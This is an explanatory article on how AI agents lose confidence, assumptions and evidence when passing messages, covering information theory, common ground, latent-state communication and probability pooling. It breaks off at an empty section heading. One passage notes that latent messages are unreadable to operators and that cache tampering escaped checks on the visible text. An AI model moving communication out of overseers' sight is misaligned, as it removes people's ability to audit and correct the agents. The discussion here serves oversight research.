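# How AI agents lose beliefs, assumptions and confidence when they send each other messages

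## What an agent believes and what its message carries

An AI agent built on a language model pursues a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a command line. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as language models combined with software scaffolding: tools, communication protocols, and memory systems that retain context. What the agent has read, tried and concluded during the task can affect the model's next output only if it is in the context, the text the model receives as input.

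When several agents work on one job, each usually has its own context, and they coordinate by sending messages. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that most existing systems use natural language for this. A typical message states a conclusion, but how sure the sender was, what it assumed and what it never checked tend to stay in the sender's context.

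How separate the contexts are depends on the software. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a documentation page for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes a main agent that starts subagents for smaller jobs. A subagent normally begins with its own instructions, the task prompt that the main agent wrote for it, a file of project notes and a list of tools. It does not receive the main agent's conversation or tool results. The main agent, in turn, receives only the subagent's final message, not its intermediate work. OpenAI's *Handoffs* documents a different default, in which the new agent takes over the conversation and sees all of it unless the programmer sets a filter. One ready-made filter removes every tool call, and much of the evidence with them. So part of the loss results from a designer's choice, whether or not the designer realizes it.

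A handoff is a message that the receiving agent will act on to continue the work. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for any transfer of control. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studies the common case, in which an agent writes a short summary of its findings and its successor has only that summary to work from. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes handoffs, which transfer operational responsibility, from ordinary communication, which shares information.

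### The server fault

Suppose that a web shop's server begins to return errors. Agent A investigates, runs a few dozen commands, and then writes to agent B, whose job is the repair: "The cache is the cause." (A cache is a store of recently used data that spares the server slower lookups.) At that moment agent A held:

- a claim, that the cache is the cause;
- a confidence of 60% in that claim;
- evidence and its source: errors rose within a minute of a jump in failed cache lookups, according to the server's own log;
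- an assumption, that the log is complete;
- a rival explanation, a slow database, which could produce the same pattern;
- a check it did not run, which was to bypass the cache for a minute and see whether the errors stop.

An agent's epistemic state consists of what it believes, how strongly it believes it, the evidence and assumptions behind the belief, and what it knows it has not checked. Only the belief itself reaches agent B. The message also lacks provenance, the record of where a claim came from and whether anyone checked it.

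An agent's "belief" is shorthand, much like the word "plan" in Reid and colleagues' work, which means that the model produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. Agent A's 60% could be a number it writes down, a word such as "probably", or an observer's estimate from its behaviour, and these may differ.

Agent B clears the cache. If it had known about the slow database and the outstanding check, it would probably have spent the minute on the check first. It couldn't tell from the message that the check hadn't been run, because an agent that had run it and was 99% sure could have written the same five words. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* finds the same pattern in less obvious places. A retrieved passage can hide doubt about whether the search covered enough, and a selected plan can hide doubt about whether the path is reliable.

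Some omissions are harmless. If agent B only had to decide which team to wake at night, and the same team looked after the cache and the database, the bare claim would be enough. A message is sufficient for a particular decision if it lets an ideal reader decide as well as they could with all the sender's evidence.

### Putting numbers on the loss

The variable Y represents the fact in question and equals 1 if the cache is the cause and 0 if it is not.

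A *probability* p is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent expects a claim to be true. The *odds* express this as the ratio p / (1 − p). Agent A's 60% gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or three to two. Odds are convenient because an agent can account for new evidence by multiplying them. If a new finding were four times as likely when the cache is at fault as when it is not, it would raise A's odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 86%.

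*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty remains, as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the possible answers. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.97 bits when one answer has a probability of 60%, and 0.08 bits when one answer has a probability of 99%. Agent A is therefore nearly as uncertain about the cache as it would be about a coin toss, but this is hard to tell from its message.

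*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y: I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the average entropy of Y that remains once Z is known. If bypassing the cache would identify the cause with certainty, the result of that check carries 0.97 bits about the cause, while the result of an unrelated coin toss carries none.

*Log loss* scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It equals −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and is measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). At 60% confidence, agent A's loss is 0.51 nats if the cache is the cause and 0.92 if it is not. If agent B reads the flat sentence as 99% certainty, its loss is 0.01 nats when the claim is true and 4.61 when it is false. If claims of this kind are true 60% of the time, agent A averages 0.67 nats and agent B averages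 1.85. Both agents hold the same claim, so the whole difference comes from the confidence missing from the message.

The lowest expected log loss anyone can reach when predicting Y from evidence Z is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z). *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses this fact to apply both measures to language-model agents. It follows that leaving one bit of information about Y out of a message raises even a perfect reader's expected log loss by 0.69 nats.

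*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often such claims turn out true: Pr(Y = 1 | stated confidence = p) = p. If a calibrated agent gives 60% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses, about sixty should be right. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. A calibrated agent can still be uninformative. If the cache causes 30% of all faults, an agent that answers "30%" every time, without examining the fault, is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify which faults the cache caused.

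### What the receiver cannot get back

Let X be the sender's state, M the message, and R whatever the receiver concludes from the message. If the message depends on the fact Y only through the sender's state, and the receiver's conclusion depends on Y only through the message, then

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data-processing inequality. Each step can keep or lose information about Y but cannot add any. The right-hand part follows from splitting the information that X and M jointly hold about Y in two ways, which gives I(Y;X) + I(Y;M|X) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;X|M). The message adds nothing about Y once the sender's state is given, so I(Y;M|X) is zero and I(Y;X) − I(Y;M) = I(Y;X|M). Mutual information is never negative, so I(Y;M) cannot exceed I(Y;X). The difference, I(Y;X|M), is what the sender knew about Y and the message left out. When it is zero, the message is sufficient. *StateBridge*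 (2026) applies the same inequality inside the models, to the sender's internal activations, the text it produces, and the numerical form in which the receiver takes that text in.

The server case illustrates the inequality. Suppose that half the time agent A sends "The cache is the cause" it is 60% sure, and half the time it is 99% sure. Agent B cannot tell these cases apart from the sentence alone. The best it can do is treat the claim as about 80% likely to be true, which is too trusting in the first case and too cautious in the second. By the entropy formula, this loses about 0.2 bits of information per message, and a stronger model in agent B's place would lose just as much.

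The two halves of the inequality also correspond to two kinds of failure. A shortfall between X and M is an omission, meaning that relevant information never entered the message. A shortfall between M and R is an uptake failure, meaning that the receiver does not take in or use information the message contains. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes both risks for a sender with a broad context and a receiver with a narrow one. A short message may omit useful information or present it in a form that the receiver cannot easily use.

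Agent B can still learn the truth in other ways despite the inequality. It can open the logs itself, run the check, or, if agent A still has its context, ask agent A a question. Any of these gives agent B a second source, and it may well end up knowing more than agent A did. General knowledge from training helps less. Agent B may have learned that people blame caches too readily, and discount every such claim, but it can't tell from this which claims rested on a completed check.

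The inequality limits what an ideal reader could extract from a message, but real models extract less. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) models a single agent that uses a long context poorly, as if it were reading a degraded copy. Messages that reorganise the context can then help the reader, though they can never contain more information than the original context. Messages add information only when the agents know different things. *PACE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent receives the same prompt, none has private evidence, and the whole transcript of their discussion adds no information about the answer. The discussion may still improve the answer because it applies more computation to the same material, but it should then be compared with more efficient uses of that computation.

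### Common ground

People also leave nearly everything out of their short messages, and they mostly understand each other because they have what *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls common ground, which consists of mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. "Mutual" is a stronger condition than "shared". In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but holding the same belief is not enough to make it common ground. Likewise, agents A and B might both have found out that the server's log lost an hour of entries, but agent A can safely leave this out only if it has reason to think that agent B knows.

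Clark and Brennan's main point is that speakers and listeners must work together to establish common ground. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. In one of their recorded conversations, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has uttered his question but hasn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara is ready to answer. The process stops when both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard that is higher when more is at stake.

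How much of this work people can do depends on the medium. Face to face, a nod takes little effort. Email lets people reread messages and revise them privately but offers little else, and the reader has to imagine a suitable context for the message. A handoff between agents is more like email than conversation, and often worse. In the chains that Liu studies, the writer has finished its turn before the successor reads the note, so the successor can't ask it a clarifying question like "have a car?".

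Agents with separate contexts therefore start without common ground about the task, even when they are copies of one model. Training gives both copies the same general knowledge of caches, but agent B still doesn't know which of the shop's three caches agent A spent its time on. If agent A's context discusses only one, "the cache" will seem clear to agent A. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls this error common-ground overestimation, in which a participant proceeds as though both sides share knowledge that they don't. Language models seem prone to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models make fewer attempts to establish understanding than people do and tend to presume common ground.

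The best measurement of the consequences comes from messages to people. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on research and business projects. They used another model to judge whether the person who had asked for the work could interpret each reply from what that person had seen. This judge agreed with the majority of five annotators about as well as the individual annotators did. Of 480 replies, 54% failed. Most of the failed replies contained at least one expression the reader could not interpret, such as "R07", an identifier from the agent's own search results. The failure rate was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use, against 40% after one or two rounds. Another agent might interpret such replies better than a person, particularly if it can open the sender's files, but an agent that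 receives only the message lacks the same information the person does.

A designer can supply some common ground by hand. One example is the project file that Anthropic's software loads into a subagent's context by default. Another would be an agreed list of names for the shop's caches.

### Who reads whom

The definitions in this section use an example in which agent A reads the server logs, agent B examines the database, and agent C decides on the repair. Arrangements of agents differ in what they preserve, as discussed in "Choosing between a chain, a hub and a full network".

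| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Where agent A's sentence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Relay chain | Each agent reads only what the previous agent wrote | To agent B; agent C sees whatever agent B wrote afterwards |
| Hub | The outer agents read only the hub, and the hub reads all of them | To the hub, here agent C, which may pass it to agent B in its own words |
| Full network | Every agent can read every other agent's messages | To agents B and C, as agent A wrote it |

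In a *relay chain*, the work moves in one direction. In Liu's experiments, eight agents each play one round of a game with hidden rules, and each receives only a note of at most 300 characters from the agent before it. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes looser relay chains in working software, where agents act in sequence and communicate through prompts.

A *hub* is an agent through which all messages between the other agents pass. Anthropic's main agent with its subagents comes close. So does the main agent in the manager-style workflow in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, which calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. Anthropic's subagents can have a tool for sending messages to other named agents, and when they use it, some messages bypass the main agent.

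In a *full network*, the agents typically write to one transcript that all of them can read, which is the set-up *PACE* analyses. A shared memory store has the same effect if every agent reads all of it. Eight agents have 28 direct links in a full network, compared with seven in a chain or around a hub. However, the agents still read only each other's messages, not each other's contexts. If agent A writes only "The cache is the cause", the transcript omits its 60% confidence, just as a note to a single successor would.

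## Why text holds less than the sender's internal state

Agent A could have stated its 60% confidence in plain English, but its message left it out. Some researchers argue that text itself is a more basic problem, because a language model's internal state holds far more than any message can carry. They argue that agents should exchange their internal states instead.

### From hidden state to message

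A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token in its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers at each position with information from earlier positions. The list a layer produces at a given position is called a *hidden state*.

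Suppose agent A has written "The" and is about to name the cause of the fault. The model multiplies the top layer's hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. There are usually more scores than numbers in that hidden state, so the scores can preserve nearly all of its information. Hidden states at lower layers and earlier positions also shaped the scores, but nobody could reconstruct those states from the scores.

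The model then converts the scores z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), where the temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread. The result might be 0.6 for "cache", 0.35 for "database" and 0.05 for everything else. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "cache", nothing in that word shows that other tokens had a combined probability of 0.4. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model writes "9" in a calculation where "6" was correct, although "6" was among its candidate tokens.

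A language model's output probabilities apply to words rather than claims, so an agent that is certain the cache caused a problem may still split its probability between "cache" and "caching".

The model adds the chosen token to its context and repeats the process. It can still draw on what it computed earlier, so later words can restore information that one word left out, as in "The cache is the cause, but I haven't ruled out the database." The rival explanation is lost only if the agent stops before mentioning it.

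Agent B receives only the text. As *KVMARK* (2026) describes, it splits the message into tokens again and processes them from its own input layer, so none of the sender's hidden states reach it. Even if agent B is a copy of the same model, it will compute different hidden states for "cache" than the sender did, because these depend on the surrounding context.

### An irreversible projection

Zhou and colleagues describe the writing of a message as a function f that maps internal states to token sequences. Many states map to the same text, so f has no exact inverse. The receiver can only estimate the sender's state h from the message, with an error of δ = ‖h − f⁻¹(f(h))‖, where f⁻¹ is an approximate decoding. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared errors over successive rounds and argue that this accumulated error makes the agents' behaviour drift apart.

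Many states can produce the same text, as agent A's five words illustrate. The drift is harder to establish with a running total of squared errors. That total can never fall, so its growth doesn't show that the agents make worse decisions. The formula also counts every difference between two states as a loss, including differences that don't affect the repair. Agent B can fix the server without reproducing agent A's hidden state. If the two agents run on different models, the distance between their states may not mean anything, because the same position in each state's list of numbers can stand for different things.

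In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen methods for exchanging internal states, Liu (2026) concludes that writing a token compresses the hidden state by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A hidden state typically has at least 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits each, though Liu conservatively gives the total as more than 40,000 bits. One token from a vocabulary of V entries can convey at most log₂ V bits, or about 15 to 17.

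The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is easy to misread because it compares a hidden state with a single token, and a message has many tokens. Three hundred tokens could convey up to 5,100 bits, although ordinary prose uses much less of that capacity. Liu acknowledges this. The 131,072 bits are also the space needed to store the hidden state, not the amount of information in it. Storing the same numbers at 64 bits each would double the figure without adding any information.

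Even a correct count of the information in a hidden state would include much that agent B doesn't need. Agent B's uncertainty about the cause is at most one bit, since the question is whether the cache is at fault. Agent A's confidence, rounded to a whole percentage, has 101 possible values and needs 6.7 bits, less than one token can convey. The section "Choosing what to send: a verdict, a probability or the evidence" covers short messages that are provably enough. Experiments also suggest that agents can leave out much of their internal state when they send it directly. *KVMARK* describes a method that sends only 10–20% of the positions in the sender's stored state, and Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, cite findings that compressed transfers of this kind match or beat full ones on several benchmarks.

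A more basic objection is that the internal state itself comes from text. For a model that reads only text, the weights and the tokens in its context determine every hidden state. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states can't hold more information about the cause than the context does. If agent A sent its whole context as text, a copy of the model could recompute the same states. A weaker model might not draw the same conclusions, but it would have all the evidence. The obstacle to sending such a message is its length rather than the use of text.

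### Medium, commitment and brevity

The gap between state and message therefore has at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

Text itself causes the loss when the content is hard to put into words. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model tells another where to insert text in a document. The written instruction doesn't convey what a formatting marker means, so the second model puts the text in the wrong place. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

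A message loses information when the sender has to commit to one word, answer or plan while others remain plausible. The sender can preserve some of that information by listing the alternatives, but has to do so deliberately.

Some information is lost because the sender keeps the message short, whether to save money, to obey a length limit or out of habit. Agent A, for example, could have added "probably" or "60%" to its message, since text can express either.

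An experiment that compares internal states with short text messages can't show whether information was lost because text couldn't express it or because the sender left it out. A fair test of text would let the sender include everything relevant, but few comparisons do this.

### Sending averaged embeddings

The method of Pham and colleagues, called CIPHER, addresses commitment directly. Instead of picking one token, the sender averages the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

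ē = Σ pᵢ eᵢ.

In the server case, the vector would be 0.6 times the embedding of "cache", plus 0.35 times that of "database", plus small contributions from other words. A message is a sequence of such vectors. The receiver takes them in at its input layer in place of ordinary word embeddings, and neither model needs further training.

The two models must share a vocabulary, but their embeddings may differ. If they do, the sender computes the average with the receiver's embeddings. The average still loses information because the vocabulary has many more tokens, each with its own probability, than an embedding has numbers. Different sets of probabilities can therefore give the same vector.

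Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER in debates, in which two models answer a question, see each other's answers and revise their own. Debates using CIPHER were 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points more accurate than debates in ordinary text. With two copies of LLaMA2-70B, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.0% on arithmetic and from 64.8% to 66.0% on school mathematics problems. Each test had 200 questions, so the smaller gain is two or three more correct answers. The models are also several generations old.

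A second experiment gives better evidence of why CIPHER helps. The researchers used averaged embeddings only where the model was unsure of the next token, and the single most likely token elsewhere. Accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER. It dropped sharply when they instead used averaged embeddings only where the model was confident. This suggests that CIPHER helps by preserving alternatives that would be lost in text when the model is unsure.

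### Sending hidden states or key-value caches

Unlike embeddings, hidden states carry the results of computation in the model's layers. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes two methods that send them. AC, by Ramesh and Li, takes the hidden state of the sender's final token and injects it at the corresponding position in the receiver. Liu's survey classes AC as a method that assumes both agents run the same model, and reports improvements of up to 27% over text. Interlat, by Du and colleagues, sends a sequence of hidden states from the last layer, which the receiver reads through a small trained adapter. The section "Passing on confidence" covers internal states that researchers use specifically to carry doubt.

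The largest messages consist of *key-value caches*. For every token, each layer of a model computes a key, which the model uses to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which is the content that later tokens receive from it. The model stores both in the cache to avoid computing them again. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that this cache can serve as a message because what the model writes next depends on the accumulated keys and values rather than on the words that produced them.

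In LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues, the receiver places the sender's key-value cache before its own at every layer. The receiver can then use the sender's context almost as if it had come at the start of the receiver's own prompt. This requires no training, but both agents must run the same model, and the software must track token positions when it joins the two caches. KVComm, by Shi and colleagues, sends only the caches of selected layers.

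Fu and colleagues' system, Cache-to-Cache, works between different models. Both models read the same question. A small trained network, the fuser, takes the caches of both and computes a correction, which it adds to the receiver's cache:

new cache = C + F(C, Cˢ),

where C is the receiver's cache at one layer, Cˢ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and F is the fuser. A trained switch at each layer decides whether to apply the correction. The fuser has to learn the translation from examples (500,000 of them in the main experiments), while the two language models stay unchanged.

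### How they compare with text

Fu and colleagues compared Cache-to-Cache with a text condition in which the sender wrote an analysis of the question and the receiver read it before answering. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and it was tested on four sets of multiple-choice questions. With three different senders, Cache-to-Cache beat text by an average of 5.4, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points. It was also faster, taking 445 milliseconds per question in one timed comparison, while text took 1,596. The sender spent 1,312 of those 1,596 milliseconds writing about 80 tokens.

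The speed gain comes from the sender writing nothing. The source of the accuracy gain is less clear. Averaged over the four tests, the receiver alone scored 37.0%, text communication with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender scored 42.6%, and Cache-to-Cache with the same sender scored 48.0%. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, Cache-to-Cache still scored 46.4%, keeping about 70% of its advantage over text. The copy had the same training and had read the same question, so it had no new information to add. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the fuser and the extra computation. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.5 points to the different understanding that the second model contributes.

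The text condition also had no training comparable to the fuser's. *HyLaT* (2026), which proposes mixing text and internal states, has a better design for comparing the two. It tests its mixed system against a text-only system and one that communicates almost entirely through internal states, and trains all three on the same data.

Replacing a message with the wrong one also tests what it contributes. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave LatentMAS receivers a key-value cache from a different question. This made little difference on standard tests. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on school mathematics with either cache. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tests, the right cache never raised accuracy by more than about 1.5 points over the wrong one, and the statistical analysis put the gain below 2.8 points. The researchers chose that margin because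 Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% over text. On medical exam questions, a blank cache lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Either the receiver benefits from any well-formed cache, or a blank one disrupts it.

The receivers in these tests could solve the questions alone, so Cheng and colleagues also built a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four invented facts, each pairing one meaningless name with another, and the receiver had to answer a four-way multiple-choice question about them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 1,500 attempts per condition.

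| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache with the right facts | 100 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| Key-value cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Key-value cache from another question | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| The right facts as text in its prompt | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly, KVComm delivered a little, and Cache-to-Cache delivered nothing the test could detect. Cheng and colleagues tested one configuration of each system and don't claim that Cache-to-Cache's published gains are false. But the result shows that a large message can change the receiver's behaviour without conveying what the sender knows.

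For the last row, Cheng and colleagues copied the facts into the prompt, so no agent had to decide what to write. They stress that this makes the row an unfair comparison between text and caches. The row is still relevant to the cause of the loss, because the receiver used the facts almost without error when the text contained them, which shows that text could convey facts this simple.

Zhang and Emu made a similar substitution, using a message from another problem, and also ran the receiver with no message. On competition mathematics, LatentMAS messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. A message from another problem produced 8.3 of those points, and the content specific to the problem produced the other 6.7. On school mathematics, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the message's content raised it by 5.2, for a net loss of 1 point. The competition results rest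 on only 60 problems, run once each, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that the content can help even when the receiver has the question, a result somewhat more favourable to internal states than Cheng and colleagues' results. Neither study tested whether a good text message would have helped as much.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) compares three types of message in one experiment. The receiver revises its answer after getting the sender's answer alone, the sender's full written reasoning, or the sender's internal state. A control group revises with no message, because a second attempt can change the answer by itself. The study presents its results as findings about particular combinations of message type and receiver instructions, not as a ranking of message types.

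### What the agents and their operators give up

The clearest benefit of sending internal states is time. The sender doesn't have to write, and with a full key-value cache the receiver doesn't have to process the sender's context again. Liu's survey gives the condition under which this pays:

time saved > set-up time + S/B + alignment time + injection time,

where S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. A key-value cache grows with the length of the context and the number of layers. Two agents on one machine may gain a lot from sharing it, while agents on a slow network may lose time.

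The agents' designer also needs access to both models' internals, which rules out agents that run on a company's servers and return only text. Text works between any two models, including those from different companies, and a team can replace one model without training a new translator.

When agents exchange vectors or caches instead of text, operators can't read the messages directly. People can roughly translate CIPHER's vectors by finding the nearest word to each, but they can't do this with a key-value cache. This is a serious problem because a wrong message can mislead the receiving agent. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, compared with 21–23% in the control condition. An operator would see a confident wrong answer and no readable message that explained it. Liu's survey cites work by Brito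 and Baquero in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with the cache. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect such changes.

For agents A and B, a longer message is a better first remedy than sending internal states. A sentence about the database and the outstanding check would take agent A a few dozen tokens, and a person could read it. Sending internal states makes more sense when both agents run the same model on the same machine, the sender's context is long, and the receiver needs much of it. Even then, the state can't contain the result of a check that agent A never ran.

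Liu also recommends sending both text and an internal state where people need to audit the exchange, with a short text stating the main point and the internal state carrying the detail. The software can attach a digital signature to show that both came from the same sender and that nobody altered them on the way, but the signature can't show that the text accurately describes the internal state.

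## Choosing what to send: a verdict, a probability or the evidence

Agent A can send a verdict, a probability or its evidence. A verdict, such as "The cache is the cause", gives only the answer or action A favours. A probability might be 60%, and the evidence might be the times at which the errors and the failed cache lookups began. The best choice depends on what the other agents know, and in some cases even an exact, perfectly calibrated probability gives the receiver no information.

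### What a probability adds to a verdict

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents can reach the best possible answer by exchanging probabilities in cases where exchanging verdicts does not get them there. The proof covers chains of clues like this one. The probability that the answer to a question is "yes" starts at 50%. Agent A's first clue moves it up or down by 20 points. Agent B's clue moves it by 15 points, in the same direction as A's first clue or the opposite one. Agent A's second clue moves it by 10 points, in the same direction as B's clue or the opposite one.

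Suppose A's first clue points up, but B's clue and A's second clue point down. Together the three clues give 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 45%, so the best answer is "no". If the agents exchange verdicts, A starts with "yes". B's clue would bring its estimate to 85% or 55%, so B answers "yes" either way, and A can't tell which way B's clue points. They settle on "yes". If they exchange probabilities, A sends 70% and B replies 55%. A can work out from this that B's clue pointed down, then add its own second clue to get 45%. With these numbers, agents that exchange verdicts miss the best answer a quarter of the time.

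The proof assumes that agents compute their probabilities exactly. Shi and colleagues also tested language models on small mazes, where one agent's map showed half the cells and the other agent's map showed the rest. For three of the four models, sending written probabilities worked no better than sending verdicts. A small network, trained on 100 mazes to correct these probabilities, at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. Some of that gain had little to do with sharing information, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained network, while for GPT-5 the network did slightly better. "Passing on confidence" covers how to get probabilities worth sending.

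### Reporting loss

Even exact probabilities can leave out something the reader needs, and Chu and Shen measure how much. In their setup, all agents share some information S, and each agent i also has private evidence Uᵢ. Agent i uses both to compute the exact probability P*ᵢ = Pr(Y = 1 | S, Uᵢ). U stands for all the private evidence and P* for all the agents' probabilities.

The *reporting loss* is the extra log loss that remains when an ideal reader gets the exact probabilities in place of the evidence:

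Δ = H(Y|S,P*) − H(Y|S,U) = I(Y;U|S,P*).

The second equality holds because anyone who has S and U can calculate P*, so H(Y|S,U) equals H(Y|S,U,P*). The result is the information about Y that the evidence adds for someone who already knows the probabilities. The definition assumes exact probabilities and an ideal reader, so a reporting loss above zero comes from the kind of message, and better forecasting by the agents can't remove it.

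### When probabilities are enough

Suppose three agents are checking whether a machine is faulty. A shared inspection report puts the probability at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each agent also reads its own instrument, which is right 70% of the time, and all three instruments indicate a fault. That reading is 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3 times as likely if the machine is faulty as if it is not, so each agent multiplies the odds by 7/3, gets 9.33 to 1, and reports a probability of 90.3%.

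A reader now has three reports of 90.3%. Averaging them gives 90.3%, which leaves out the added support from three separate instruments agreeing. Multiplying the three odds gives about 813, or 99.9%, which is too high because every agent's figure includes the same inspection report, so the product counts it three times. Dividing twice by the inspection report's odds of 4 removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of 50.8, or 98.1%. The difference matters if a mistake would be serious, because 99.9% understates the chance that the machine is sound by a factor of about sixteen.

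For n agents the rule is

O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / Oₛⁿ⁻¹,

where Oᵢ is the odds that agent i reports and Oₛ is the odds from the shared evidence alone. Chu and Shen take the rule from work that Bordley published in 1982. It's exact when the private readings are conditionally independent, which here means that once the machine's true state and the shared evidence are known, an error in one instrument says nothing about errors in the others. The reporting loss is then zero.

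They tested the rule on this kind of task with two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model. The models estimated the individual probabilities and a formula combined them. The corrected rule gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings, with an average log loss of 0.440 nats. Averaging the probabilities gave a loss of 0.514, and multiplying the odds without the correction did worst, at 0.560.

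But the probability reports took 33.6 tokens to send here, more than the 24 tokens for the three raw readings. The probabilities also needed four model calls, whereas a reader could process the raw readings in one. Sending a probability only saves space when the evidence behind it is longer than the probability report.

### When probabilities are not enough

In Chu and Shen's main counterexample, a customer orders a connector that comes in two equally common types. Agent A knows which type the customer ordered, and agent B knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each agent reports the probability that the order was filled correctly. Whichever type A sees, the delivered one is equally likely to match or differ, so A reports 50%. B reports 50% for the same reason. Both figures are exact, and both would have been the same if the agents had seen the other type.

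The two types together determine the answer, but a reader who gets only the two probabilities learns nothing. The reporting loss is log 2 − 0, or about 0.69 nats, which is the entire one bit of initial uncertainty. Further rounds of sharing probabilities wouldn't help, because each agent already knew that the other would answer 50%.

The two agents also agree perfectly, but that doesn't show that their estimate is accurate. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 implies that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and take turns stating their estimates will end up agreeing. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a problem with the same structure as the connector order to show that the agreed estimate can still be far from the one the agents would reach by pooling their evidence. They prove that agreement brings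 accuracy when the pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, meaning that learning one is worth less to someone who already has the other. The connector types are the opposite, *complements*. Learning the ordered type doesn't improve the forecast of someone who knows neither type, but it lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to zero for someone who knows the delivered one.

Probabilities can still convey complementary evidence if the numbers happen to be enough for the recipient to infer it. In the clue example, 55% could only mean that agent B's clue pointed down, but in the connector case, 50% could mean either type.

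In a larger version of the task, the order also specified a capacity and an operating temperature, and the product had to meet both. Chu and Shen held out 60 combinations of order and product for the test. The pooled probabilities gave the right answer for 44 of them, while a language model that received the specifications themselves got all 60 right.

The pooled probabilities gave 44 correct answers, or 73%, which is about what a reader would score by answering "incompatible" every time. That answer is right for 46 of the 64 possible combinations, or 72%. A reader who sees only the two agents' probabilities has no more accurate policy, because neither probability depends on the connector type the agent saw, so they never justify putting the chance of a match above 50%.

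Chu and Shen tested whether the formula for reporting loss predicts real performance by building a task in which they could vary the loss. Two agents each received a noisy sensor reading and one digit, either 0 or 1, of a two-digit code. Whether the digits matched was a further clue to the answer, but one digit alone was uninformative. Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss from 0 to 0.69 nats across nine settings by changing how reliable that clue was. With the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for pooling probabilities was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction.

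Three of the settings had equally hard questions, in the sense that the best achievable loss with all the evidence was 0.300 nats in each. The predicted reporting losses were 0.074, 0.306 and 0.393 nats, and the measured penalties were 0.069, 0.325 and 0.393. This is good evidence that the penalty came from what the probabilities left out rather than from differences in difficulty.

The smaller Qwen model fit the prediction much less well. It misjudged some of its own probabilities, and when it received all the evidence, it gave invalid answers in 19 of 288 cases. The scoring penalized invalid answers heavily, and with these included, pooled probabilities beat the full evidence in six of the nine settings. When a model is weak, combining imperfect probabilities with a formula can be safer than having the model reason from all the evidence.

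### Sending facts without the sender's gloss

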